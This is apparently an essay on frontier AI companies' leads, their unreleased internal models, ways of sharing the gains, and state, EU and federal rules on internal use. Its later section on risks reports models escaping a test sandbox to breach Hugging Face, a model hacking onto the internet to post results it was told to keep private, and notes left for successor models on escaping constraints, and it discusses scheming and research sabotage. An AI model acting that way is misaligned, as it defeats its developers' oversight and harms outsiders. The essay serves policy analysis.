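The difference in ability that a three-month lead represents can grow. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a three-month lead equals 3.5 points. If both companies doubled their pace, the same lead would equal seven points, almost as much as the average eight-point gap between open-weight and closed models in early 2026. This may be how companies with what Cunningham and colleagues call "relatively small gaps in technical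 skill" could end up with very different amounts of power.

The lead also grows in months only if the leader uses it to gain something the follower lacks. The leader could attract more investment and buy more chips, or hire the follower's best researchers. Spillovers to the follower shorten the lead.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the loop would have to be to keep AI progress accelerating by itself, without any growth in the number of human researchers or the amount of compute. Their condition is

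(return to research) × (effect of better models on research) × (effect of better algorithms on models) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so the return is 1. To estimate the effect of better algorithms, they use the relationship between training compute and scores on Epoch's index, where multiplying effective compute by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points.

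A model that scores one point higher on the index must therefore raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual increase at 9%, which would be too little.

The 9% comes from the fourfold gain that Anthropic employees reported with Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues spread this gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. A 9% gain compounded 16 times is about fourfold. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of between 1.4 and two times, and even a twofold gain would be only 4.4% per point.

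The threshold is also uncertain. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a figure from research published in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold growth a year. Using that estimate and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, below their own estimate of 9%. The loop would then already be strong enough, if the employees' fourfold gain were real.

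Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold instead. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing twice as fast as Cunningham and colleagues assumed, while algorithmic efficiency still triples each year, the threshold rises to about 31%.

In Anthropic's October polls, staff reported twice the productivity gain they had reported with Mythos 5, which suggests a stronger loop. If the newer model scored less than five points higher than Mythos 5, the reported gain would be more than 15% per point. But outsiders don't know the newer model's score, and the polls are weak evidence of how much the company's research sped up.

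Cunningham and colleagues expect AI's effect on research to keep growing as models improve, but they also explain why an acceleration might be only a temporary "growth spurt". AI may improve some parts of training much more than others, and some parts have little room for improvement. If code already runs at half the speed the hardware allows, AI can at most double its speed. AlphaEvolve's 23% improvement to Gemini's training code was subject to this kind of limit. After enough such improvements, further progress depends on parts of the process where AI may be less useful.

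In another loop, better models bring in revenue or investment, which pays for compute and data that help produce still better models. This is perhaps the most likely way for a leader to increase its lead in months, because chips that one company buys are not available to its rivals. But a developer that stopped selling its models to protect its lead would weaken this loop unless investors replaced the lost revenue. They could do so for a while, since outside investment still funds most of AI companies' spending.

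Faster progress doesn't prove that the research feedback loop is strong. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of this feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. In its model, progress can be rapid without improvements amplifying one another, and amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration.

OpenAI's recent progress may be an example of the latter. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures on how well the company's models predict text they haven't seen, a measure of progress in pretraining. The models improved much faster in 2026 than before. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the company attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. But Pachocki thinks AI-driven research could bring many fundamental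 advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

### What rankings of public models can't show

No single company has pulled away so far, which may be a sign that leads have not been compounding strongly. Epoch AI tracked which model had the highest score on its index at any time. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Another 17 models took the top position between February 2024 and June 2026, and each typically held it for about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* concludes that competition has become much fiercer.

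But Epoch tracks which model leads, not which company. When OpenAI's o1 replaced its o1-mini in December 2024, OpenAI stayed in the lead. From o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI made five of the six leading models. The other, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, led for at most about three weeks. OpenAI was therefore ahead for more than a year in total, longer than GPT-4's lead.

The margins were often small. Epoch treats any higher score as a new lead, even when the difference is well within the uncertainty of the scores. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0. If Fable 5 had scored half a point higher, Anthropic would have overtaken OpenAI in the ranking, although customers would probably not have noticed a difference.

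A close public ranking can also hide a larger gap between internal models. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview by late February 2026, when the best public model in Epoch's data, GPT-5.3 Codex, scored 155.9. Epoch gives no score for Mythos Preview, but Fable 5, a model of the same class, scored about 161. If Mythos Preview would have scored the same, Anthropic had a model roughly five points better than the best public one. That is more than four months of progress at 14 points a year.

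Anthropic was not necessarily four months ahead of OpenAI. On 23 April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored slightly higher than Fable 5. If OpenAI's staff had been using their model since February too, the two companies were about level. If they got it only shortly before release, Anthropic had been ahead by nearly two months. We can't tell which from the public scores.

OpenAI's figures on text prediction give a rare view of an unreleased model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that they show a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the company's next internal model. OpenAI's internal model is therefore ahead of its public ones, at least in pretraining. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI is also ahead of its rivals, because developers train on different data and divide text into tokens differently,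 so their scores aren't directly comparable.

Companies also choose when to release their models. A developer with a growing internal lead could sell models only slightly better than its rivals', and the public ranking would look as close as it does now.

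## Ways to share the gains without releasing the model

A developer that doesn't release its best model can still share some of the benefit. It can lend the model to chosen organisations, publish the research the model produces, or sell results to customers who can't query the model freely. Governments and foundations can also claim part of the income later.

| Arrangement | Who gains first | Who chooses them | What the developer keeps |
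|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted release | Selected organisations and people who use their software | The developer | The model, any fees and control over access |
| Publishing results | Anyone who can use the results | Nobody, though the developer chooses the problems | The model and much of the credit |
| Selling outcomes | Paying customers | The developer and the customer, by contract | The model, a fee and perhaps a share of the discovery |
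| Public claims on income | Citizens or a foundation's beneficiaries | Governments or trustees | The model and the rest of the income |

### Lending the model to chosen organisations

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) lists partners including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic said more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could use the model to scan their own code and open-source programs. In June the company decided to add about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so.

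Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Split equally, that is up to $2 million each for the first 50 organisations, or up to $500,000 each for 200. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June. If they had used all the credits by then, each flaw would have cost $10,000 in model time at list price. The count is Anthropic's own, and it covers flaws found, whether or not they had been fixed. A flaw stays dangerous until users install a fix.

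When a partner fixes an open-source program, everyone who runs the program gets the fix, so many of the people who benefit are outside the project. Companies tend to leave this shared work to one another, and Anthropic's credits make it cheaper to do.

Organisations outside the project still end up worse off than those inside. Suppose a bank has 100 serious flaws in its systems, 70 in software that other companies also use and 30 in code it wrote itself. If Glasswing's partners fix all the shared flaws, a bank outside the project still has the other 30, which a bank inside could use the model to look for. A security company in the project gains a larger advantage, because it also learns how to use the model in the services it sells, months before a rival that Anthropic didn't choose.

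Fixes can also endanger organisations that are slow to install them. Anthropic explains that researchers who find a flaw usually wait 90 days before publishing the details, or about 45 days after a fix becomes available. But attackers can work from the fix itself, as Epoch AI's Firefox experiment showed. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a vendor writing for businesses outside Glasswing, expects these businesses to be exposed for less time where the project covers their software and for longer where it doesn't.

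Anthropic hopes the project will help create a "permanent advantage for defenders". Whether it does depends on which defenders have access, since attackers can target organisations that Anthropic left out. Adding members protects more organisations, but every new account is another that a thief could take over. Choosing members by how many outsiders rely on their software would spread the benefit furthest for a given number of accounts. Anthropic chooses the members for now. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Anthropic has set no date for its plan to hand the project to an independent body that includes public-sector organisations.

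OpenAI restricted only the strongest hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra. A company outside the small group of trusted testers is at a disadvantage in security work, but can use the same model as everyone else for the rest of its business. OpenAI said at the launch it planned to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

A developer that publishes a model's results doesn't have to choose who receives them. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by the unreleased model it had started training on 28 August. The manuscripts form 372 families, each with a main result and sometimes its consequences or alternative proofs.

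OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. If each of the 372 groups covers one problem, the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Nearly all the results came from a single agent responding to a single prompt. The average result took about as much compute as ChatGPT Pro, a product OpenAI sells, uses in three hours of thinking.

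By late November, only about 42% of the main results in the collection had proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thought some of the rest would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

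The first errors emerged within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated both an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised another 14, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory, and thought only seven were relevant.

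The low rate of withdrawals, three out of 722, mostly reflects how much checking people had done, so it is too early to use it as an error rate for the collection.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has much stronger support. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, developed it with an internal version of Claude and released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified that it was correct.

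The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks of Alpöge's proof. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people then compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that he had proved exactly the statement in Mathlib, not a slightly different one. Finally, several independent programs checked the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound.

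This certificate covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims a proof of a more general version, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In early December the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for solving the classical problem, had not decided whether to award him the prize.

Nobody yet fully understands the proof. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Associated Press that a paper normally gives its reader a deep understanding of why a result is true. He thought he would very likely be satisfied with the proof because a computer had checked it, but he would still have to work through it himself.

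Society's gain also depends on when someone would have proved the hypothesis without Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shown it to other mathematicians months before Claude's proof. Mathematicians are still checking his draft. If it is correct, Claude's proof brought the answer forward by months at most, though it may contain ideas that Masullo's doesn't.

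### Why theorems spread and the ability to prove them doesn't

Hundreds of papers and books explore what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true. Mathematicians who assumed the hypothesis to prove a result, such as a fact about prime numbers, can now drop that assumption. They don't need Claude or permission from Anthropic, and they don't have to understand the 17 million lines.

The proof doesn't help her much with an unrelated problem. If OpenAI's model could solve that problem with three hours' worth of ChatGPT Pro compute, she could probably afford the attempt. But she can't query the model, and OpenAI decides which problems to run it on, so she has to hope that OpenAI chooses hers.

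Mathematicians usually share some of that ability with one another through their proofs. A reader who understands a new argument can reuse its technique elsewhere, but a proof nobody understands spreads only the result, at least until someone explains it. OpenAI's manuscripts vary in this respect. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at cited other authors better.

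The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine unpaid mathematicians who advise AI companies, has proposed rules for releasing mathematical results produced by AI. The group formed after OpenAI approached some of its members, but it is independent of the company. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, asks developers to publish significant results as soon as possible and to pay for the work of understanding them. Existing nonprofit institutions would distribute the money, so that developers don't decide which parts of mathematics people study.

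AGMAI also wants each release to include the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It wants developers that release many results at once to say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve. OpenAI did some of this. It published compute estimates, figures on the number of problems attempted, and summaries of the reasoning behind ten families, and it promised to fund workshops and conferences. But it put the manuscripts in its own repository, while AGMAI had asked for one that no AI developer controls. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the company is exploring community-hosted alternatives.

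Sutherland thinks OpenAI should also publish the problems the model failed to solve, not just their number. The list would be useful to people without access to the model, because a doctoral student could choose a problem from it.

AGMAI would prefer that developers not test advanced problems at all on models closed to outsiders. It warns of a two-tier system in which developers get ahead of the rest of the field, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, called the October release a demonstration of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI (AHM, 2026).

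If developers followed AGMAI's preference, everyone would have the same tools, but some mathematical results would come later or not at all. The two tiers of access may also be temporary. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions and partial solutions that an internal version of Astra had found, using tokens worth roughly $2,000 at the prices of OpenAI's Sol model. OpenAI has since put Astra on sale, so outsiders can now try similar problems. It has given no release date for the model behind the October manuscripts.

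### Who gets the credit

Publishing can leave a developer with much of the credit even when outsiders did part of the work. On 23 September, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, 2026). A group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

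Both accounts could be true, since Claude may have helped with a discovery that the group had largely made already. Only a detailed record of what the group told Claude and what Claude then added could settle how much each contributed.

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who were themselves working on the Navier–Stokes equation, made a more serious accusation against OpenAI. They alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas, then put about $15 million of compute into finding a solution. OpenAI denies this, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

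Academics depend on credit for jobs and grants. If they come to expect that a developer will announce what they type into its model, some will stop using the model for unpublished work. They would lose a useful tool, and the developer would lose customers and possible discoveries.

### Selling outcomes

The parties can agree by contract, before the work begins, who will own a discovery. Such contracts would matter more under the compromise Mills describes, in which companies keep their strongest models internal and sell products built on them. A customer could send a problem and receive a molecule, a design or a proof. The customer would see too few of the model's answers to distil the model easily, and the developer could refuse a dangerous request before running it.

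Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, already has contracts of this kind. Under one it announced in January 2024, Isomorphic keeps its models and supplies candidate drugs to the drug maker Eli Lilly. Lilly agreed to pay $45 million upfront and up to $1.7 billion more if the work met agreed goals, plus royalties on sales.

OpenAI has described similar plans. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) that licensing, agreements based on intellectual property and outcome-based pricing would let the company share in the value its models create. She expected this in fields including drug discovery and energy, but gave no percentages or contract terms.

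Paying the AI developer a share of the proceeds instead of a fee can help a customer that has little money. Suppose a small biotechnology company has a project with a 5% chance of producing a drug worth $400 million to it. The project is worth $20 million on average, so a 10% share is worth $2 million to the developer. A $2 million fee would cost the customer the same on average, but it would have to pay even if the project failed. If the drug succeeds and patients gain another $600 million beyond what they pay, the developer's $40 million is 4% of the total value.

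The developer could demand much more than 10% if nobody else had a comparable model. A customer that can wait a few months for a rival's public model has a better bargaining position, so the terms partly depend on how long the developer's lead lasts. Customers also have to show the developer their most promising problems, and unless the contract forbids it, the developer could turn down a project and pursue the idea itself.

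Outcome contracts are a poor way to share the gains from research whose results can't be sold. A developer paid a share of the proceeds has little reason to work on a disease whose patients can't pay for treatment, or on a theorem with no commercial use.

### Public claims on the income

A *windfall clause* is a binding promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed the idea in *The Windfall Clause*, with the threshold set as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

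Suppose that figure is $120 trillion, and a company promises to give away 1% of any annual profit between $120 billion and $1.2 trillion, and 20% of anything above that. If it earned $200 billion, it would give away $800 million. If it earned $2 trillion, it would give away about $171 billion, or 8.5% of its profit.

The main objection is that the promise will be hardest to enforce when it matters most. By then the company could afford years of litigation, or could move its profits into a business that never signed. The usual reply is that companies should sign early, while the promise seems cheap because they think such large profits are unlikely. That makes them more willing to sign, but enforcing the promise would still take courts or governments strong enough to deal with a company of that size.

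A government can tax a company without its consent. But the company can shift profit to low-tax countries, and using its own model internally doesn't produce a sale to tax. If it reinvests everything it gains, it may report little profit for years. A government could instead tax data centres or their electricity, since both are hard to hide. That would cover internal use, though it would also raise the cost of research that never earns anything.

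Shareholders benefit from a developer's internal use of its models as well as from its products, because investors pay more for a company whose private research is going well. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation received about 26% of the company. Governments could also hold shares in developers and use the income for public services or payments to citizens.

How much the public gains from government-owned shares in a developer depends on how the government gets them. At the $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic's listing, buying 5% of the company would cost $75 billion. That price already includes the profits investors expect, so the public would gain only if the company did better than expected. Shares that a developer gives the government, perhaps in return for public land or contracts, would transfer more to the public.

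Critics of public shareholding argue that a government may regulate a company more gently if it shares in the profits. Holding the shares in a separate fund without voting rights would reduce this conflict of interest. Governments already have a similar interest, since corporation tax gives them part of every company's profit.

Publicly funded compute would help outside researchers directly. The US National Science Foundation began such a pilot, the National AI Research Resource, in January 2024. Giving 10,000 academics as much model time as the median OpenAI researcher used in August would cost about $1.5 billion a year.

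A public funder can't buy time on a model that its developer won't sell, and much of its money would go to developers as ordinary revenue. Supporters of public funding can reply that the released models are still very capable, and that the funder can choose problems with no commercial value and require researchers to publish what they find. A government could also accept time on internal models as part of a developer's payment, which would let outsiders choose some of the problems while the model stayed inside the company.

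## Risks to outsiders and the laws that cover internal use

A model can harm people who aren't allowed to use it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents on consecutive days, both caused by systems the public had never had access to. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes both incidents.

### What has already happened

OpenAI once tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model could hack with their usual safeguards removed. The models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and data. Hugging Face's site held the answers to the test, but the company had no part in the testing.

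The other incident involved an unreleased model that had attracted attention in May for its mathematical ability. OpenAI had told it to keep its benchmark results private, but the model hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site. OpenAI took the model out of use, improved its safeguards and then resumed using it internally.

The Hugging Face breach happened during a test, so a rule that covered only internal deployment in the strict sense might miss it. OpenAI's staff liked and relied on the model in the GitHub case. An employee who writes under the name Roon saw it as a good sign for safety that the company had withdrawn the model even though this slowed its own research.

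OpenAI did not disclose the GitHub incident until at least ten weeks after it happened. In the meantime, it publicised the same model's mathematical work without mentioning its misbehaviour.

Transformer also cites a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's constraints. The report describes no harm to outsiders from the notes, but they suggest how an internal model could affect its successors before anyone notices.

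### What people fear could happen

Other risks are still hypothetical. An employee could misuse a model that has no safeguards, for example to plan a large cyberattack, or could use an internal model to pass that model's parameters to a foreign government. Kwon and Casper point out that an employee with permission to rewrite a model's standing instructions could also redirect it towards harm by accident. Neither they nor Transformer describes a case of an insider doing any of this with a frontier model. Outsiders have broken into developers' systems, as in the 2023 theft of information from OpenAI, so a criminal might be able to misuse an internal model without working at the company.

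A model could also sabotage the research it is supposed to speed up. It might change a few numbers, hide an inconvenient result or steer researchers towards a dead end. Researchers would find this hard to detect because they don't already know the right answer. Customers could then use a public model with a flaw that an internal model introduced months earlier.

Stix and colleagues are most concerned about "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. If a company used such a model to automate AI research, or to replace its safety researchers, the model could gain access to more and more resources while doing its ordinary work. The GitHub incident shows that a model can disobey and get past controls, but it isn't evidence of a long-term plan. In Transformer's view, misbehaviour is more likely to come from a model trying too hard to follow orders.

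Stix and colleagues also argue that a very rapid internal improvement in AI could let the company that controls the model gather power without outsiders noticing, and that this could disrupt democratic institutions gradually or suddenly. One reason for concern is that large organisations normally need many people's cooperation, and some of those people may refuse to take part in something illegal, or may report it. A company with AI agents that comply with any request would need fewer people.

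The further one company gets ahead of its rivals, the more plausible it is that it could dominate a country. Rivals seem to have been weeks or months behind in 2026, which is probably too small a gap for that. But this estimate leaves out unreleased models, and the danger would come from those.

A company that considers only its own profit will accept too much of any risk that falls on others. Suppose an unrestricted internal model would earn a developer $15 million, with a 1% chance of causing $2 billion of damage to other companies. The expected damage is $20 million, so society loses $5 million on average. If the developer expects to pay for only a quarter of any damage, its expected cost is $5 million and it still comes out $10 million ahead on average.

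### California

California's SB 53 was the only state law on frontier AI safety in effect when Transformer reported on the incidents in July. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Its main duties on internal use apply only to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

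Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party. It must then publish a report with the release date, the intended uses and, if it is a large developer, summaries of its risk assessments. Using the model internally or giving it to outsiders mainly for testing doesn't trigger this requirement.

A large developer must also publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

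The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The company must follow its framework.

Every three months, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. If the developer made no assessment that quarter, it seems to have nothing to summarise. Its framework determines how often it assesses this risk and how thoroughly.

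As of July, a single AI Science Advisor at the office was responsible for reviewing these summaries. The public can't read them, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have made them public. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) lists publication of internal-use assessments among its requirements. According to Transformer, legislators dropped the publication requirement after fierce opposition from companies.

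A large developer breaks the law if it ignores its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it, and California's Attorney General can enforce the law, according to the California Legislature's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025). Transformer therefore goes a little too far in calling the resulting oversight "strictly voluntary". But SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the framework, so a company with a weak one could comply fully. Because the summaries are confidential, outsiders also can't tell whether a company has sent them on time or written anything useful in them.

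### Why the July breach may not have been reportable

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Mackenzie Arnold, an AI policy specialist quoted by Transformer, said the Hugging Face breach seemingly wouldn't qualify as a reportable incident in any of the three states that have passed such laws.

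The definitions support him. A developer must report the theft of a model's parameters, or loss of control of a model, only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk must also be reported, but that means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage. The developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk.

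The GitHub incident comes closest to this last definition because the model was evading its developer's controls. But a prosecutor would have to show that the model had used deception, not just disobeyed, and that posting benchmark results made a catastrophe more likely. If the incident had qualified, OpenAI would have had to tell California within 15 days. Because incident reports are also confidential, the public might still have heard nothing until July.

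### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought the act close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the two laws use the same definition of catastrophic risk and require identical frameworks.

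New York's version is stricter in a few ways. The bill text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each risk. The developer must send summaries of its internal-use assessments to a new office in the Department of Financial Services every three months, unless the office approves a different schedule proposed by the developer. It must also report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days.

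The Department of Financial Services will also be able to issue regulations. According to Transformer, these could in theory specify what the summaries must contain. Doing so could correct the main weakness of California's system without a new law.

A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before it develops or runs a frontier model in New York, and renew it every two years. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. It doesn't have to list the company's models, so Anthropic could file one without disclosing Model 2.

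Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits beginning a year later. It was the first state law to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether the developer has complied with the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries.

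The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. It can't have a financial interest in the company, and the company can't make the auditor's fee depend on the result. The company must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and it can require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict note-taking.

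This kind of audit would show whether a company skipped a risk assessment that its framework requires, but it might not show that the framework was too weak, because the auditor checks whether the company followed its own plan. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, told Transformer that none of the state laws requires safety practices to meet a minimum standard.

Both states can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In Illinois, only the Attorney General can bring a case, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. A company with $20 billion of annual revenue takes in $3 million about every 80 minutes. Bad publicity may therefore deter such a company more than the fine, but most of what it reports about internal use is secret.

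### The European Union

It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company places a system on the market or puts it into service. Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" to include a company's own use. The exemption could therefore end once staff use a model for their work.

But much of what frontier developers do with internal models is AI research. If a model writes training code for its successor, a regulator could call this the company's own use of a working product, while the company could call it research. Kwon and Casper don't think the Act clearly settles which is right. They cite scholars who warn that companies could avoid the Act's requirements by organising commercial work as research.

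The Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice avoids part of this problem. Developers who sign the Code agree to assess and reduce severe risks throughout a model's life, not just when they release it. They must carry out lighter evaluations along the way, for example when a model gets more computing power or new tools. They must also report serious incidents, which Kwon and Casper say include serious cybersecurity breaches, even if the developer never releases the model.

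This may be a lower threshold than California's. A breach like the one at Hugging Face might be reportable under the Code even though it killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage.

The Code is weaker on routine reporting. According to Kwon and Casper, developers owe regulators a detailed report on a model's abilities and test results only when they place it on the market. For a model used only internally, regulators mainly receive the company's general safety framework. They can request more information, but they first have to know there is something to ask about.

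*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, groups the Code with the California and New York laws as rules that require developers to produce risk reports on internal use. Kwon and Casper's narrower reading of the Code seems better supported for models that a company never releases, because they identify the commitment that makes the detailed report depend on release. A developer could still follow Maheshwari and colleagues' advice and write one report that would satisfy the Code and both laws.

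### Voluntary arrangements in Washington

The federal government has relied on voluntary agreements with companies. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order encouraging developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts proposed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

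The 30 days are counted back from a release, so a developer that never releases a model has no date on which to offer access. The government's framework for these reviews was also confidential. On 9 September, advocates asked Trump to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

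The companies promised to monitor their models "during training and deployment" and to ensure that the models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The second promise is meant to prevent the kind of incident that happened at OpenAI in July. Under the accord, an internal team and an outside auditor separately check that each company's controls work, and both report to an independent committee of the company's board.

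Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common auditor or testing method. The companies plan to meet regularly to develop standards. Each company can choose its auditor, as with the Illinois audits, but the accord has no fines. Auditors report their findings to the company's board, and the accord states no duty to publish them or send them to a regulator.

The accord could still do more than the state laws in one respect, because auditors learn more by testing whether a company's controls work than by checking whether the company followed its plan. The usefulness of these tests will depend on what the auditors can see and whether anyone outside the company learns what they find.

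| Rule | What it covers inside the company | Reports on internal use | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Own use, unless it counts as research; for signatories of the Code, the model's whole life | General safety framework and serious incidents, to EU regulators | Regulators, who can request more |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk from large developers' internal use | Summaries to the Office of Emergency Services every three months or on the company's own schedule; critical incidents within 15 days | One adviser, as of July 2026; the Attorney General enforces |
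| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | Summaries every three months or on an agreed schedule; critical incidents within 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services; the Attorney General enforces |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | The same | Summaries every three months or on another schedule, to the state's emergency management agency; critical incidents within 72 hours | Independent auditor from 2028; the Attorney General enforces |
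| White House Accord | Monitoring during training and deployment | Internal and outside auditors' findings, to a committee of the company's board | An outside auditor who works with the company |

### A model used for four months and then abandoned

Suppose a large California developer with staff in New York and Illinois finishes training a model in January 2027. Its researchers use the model every day from 1 February to 31 May. The company then replaces it with a better one and never offers the first model to anyone outside.

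California law does not require a public report on this model because the company never deployed it in the legal sense. The law would have required one if the company had given a single customer access to the model for ordinary work.

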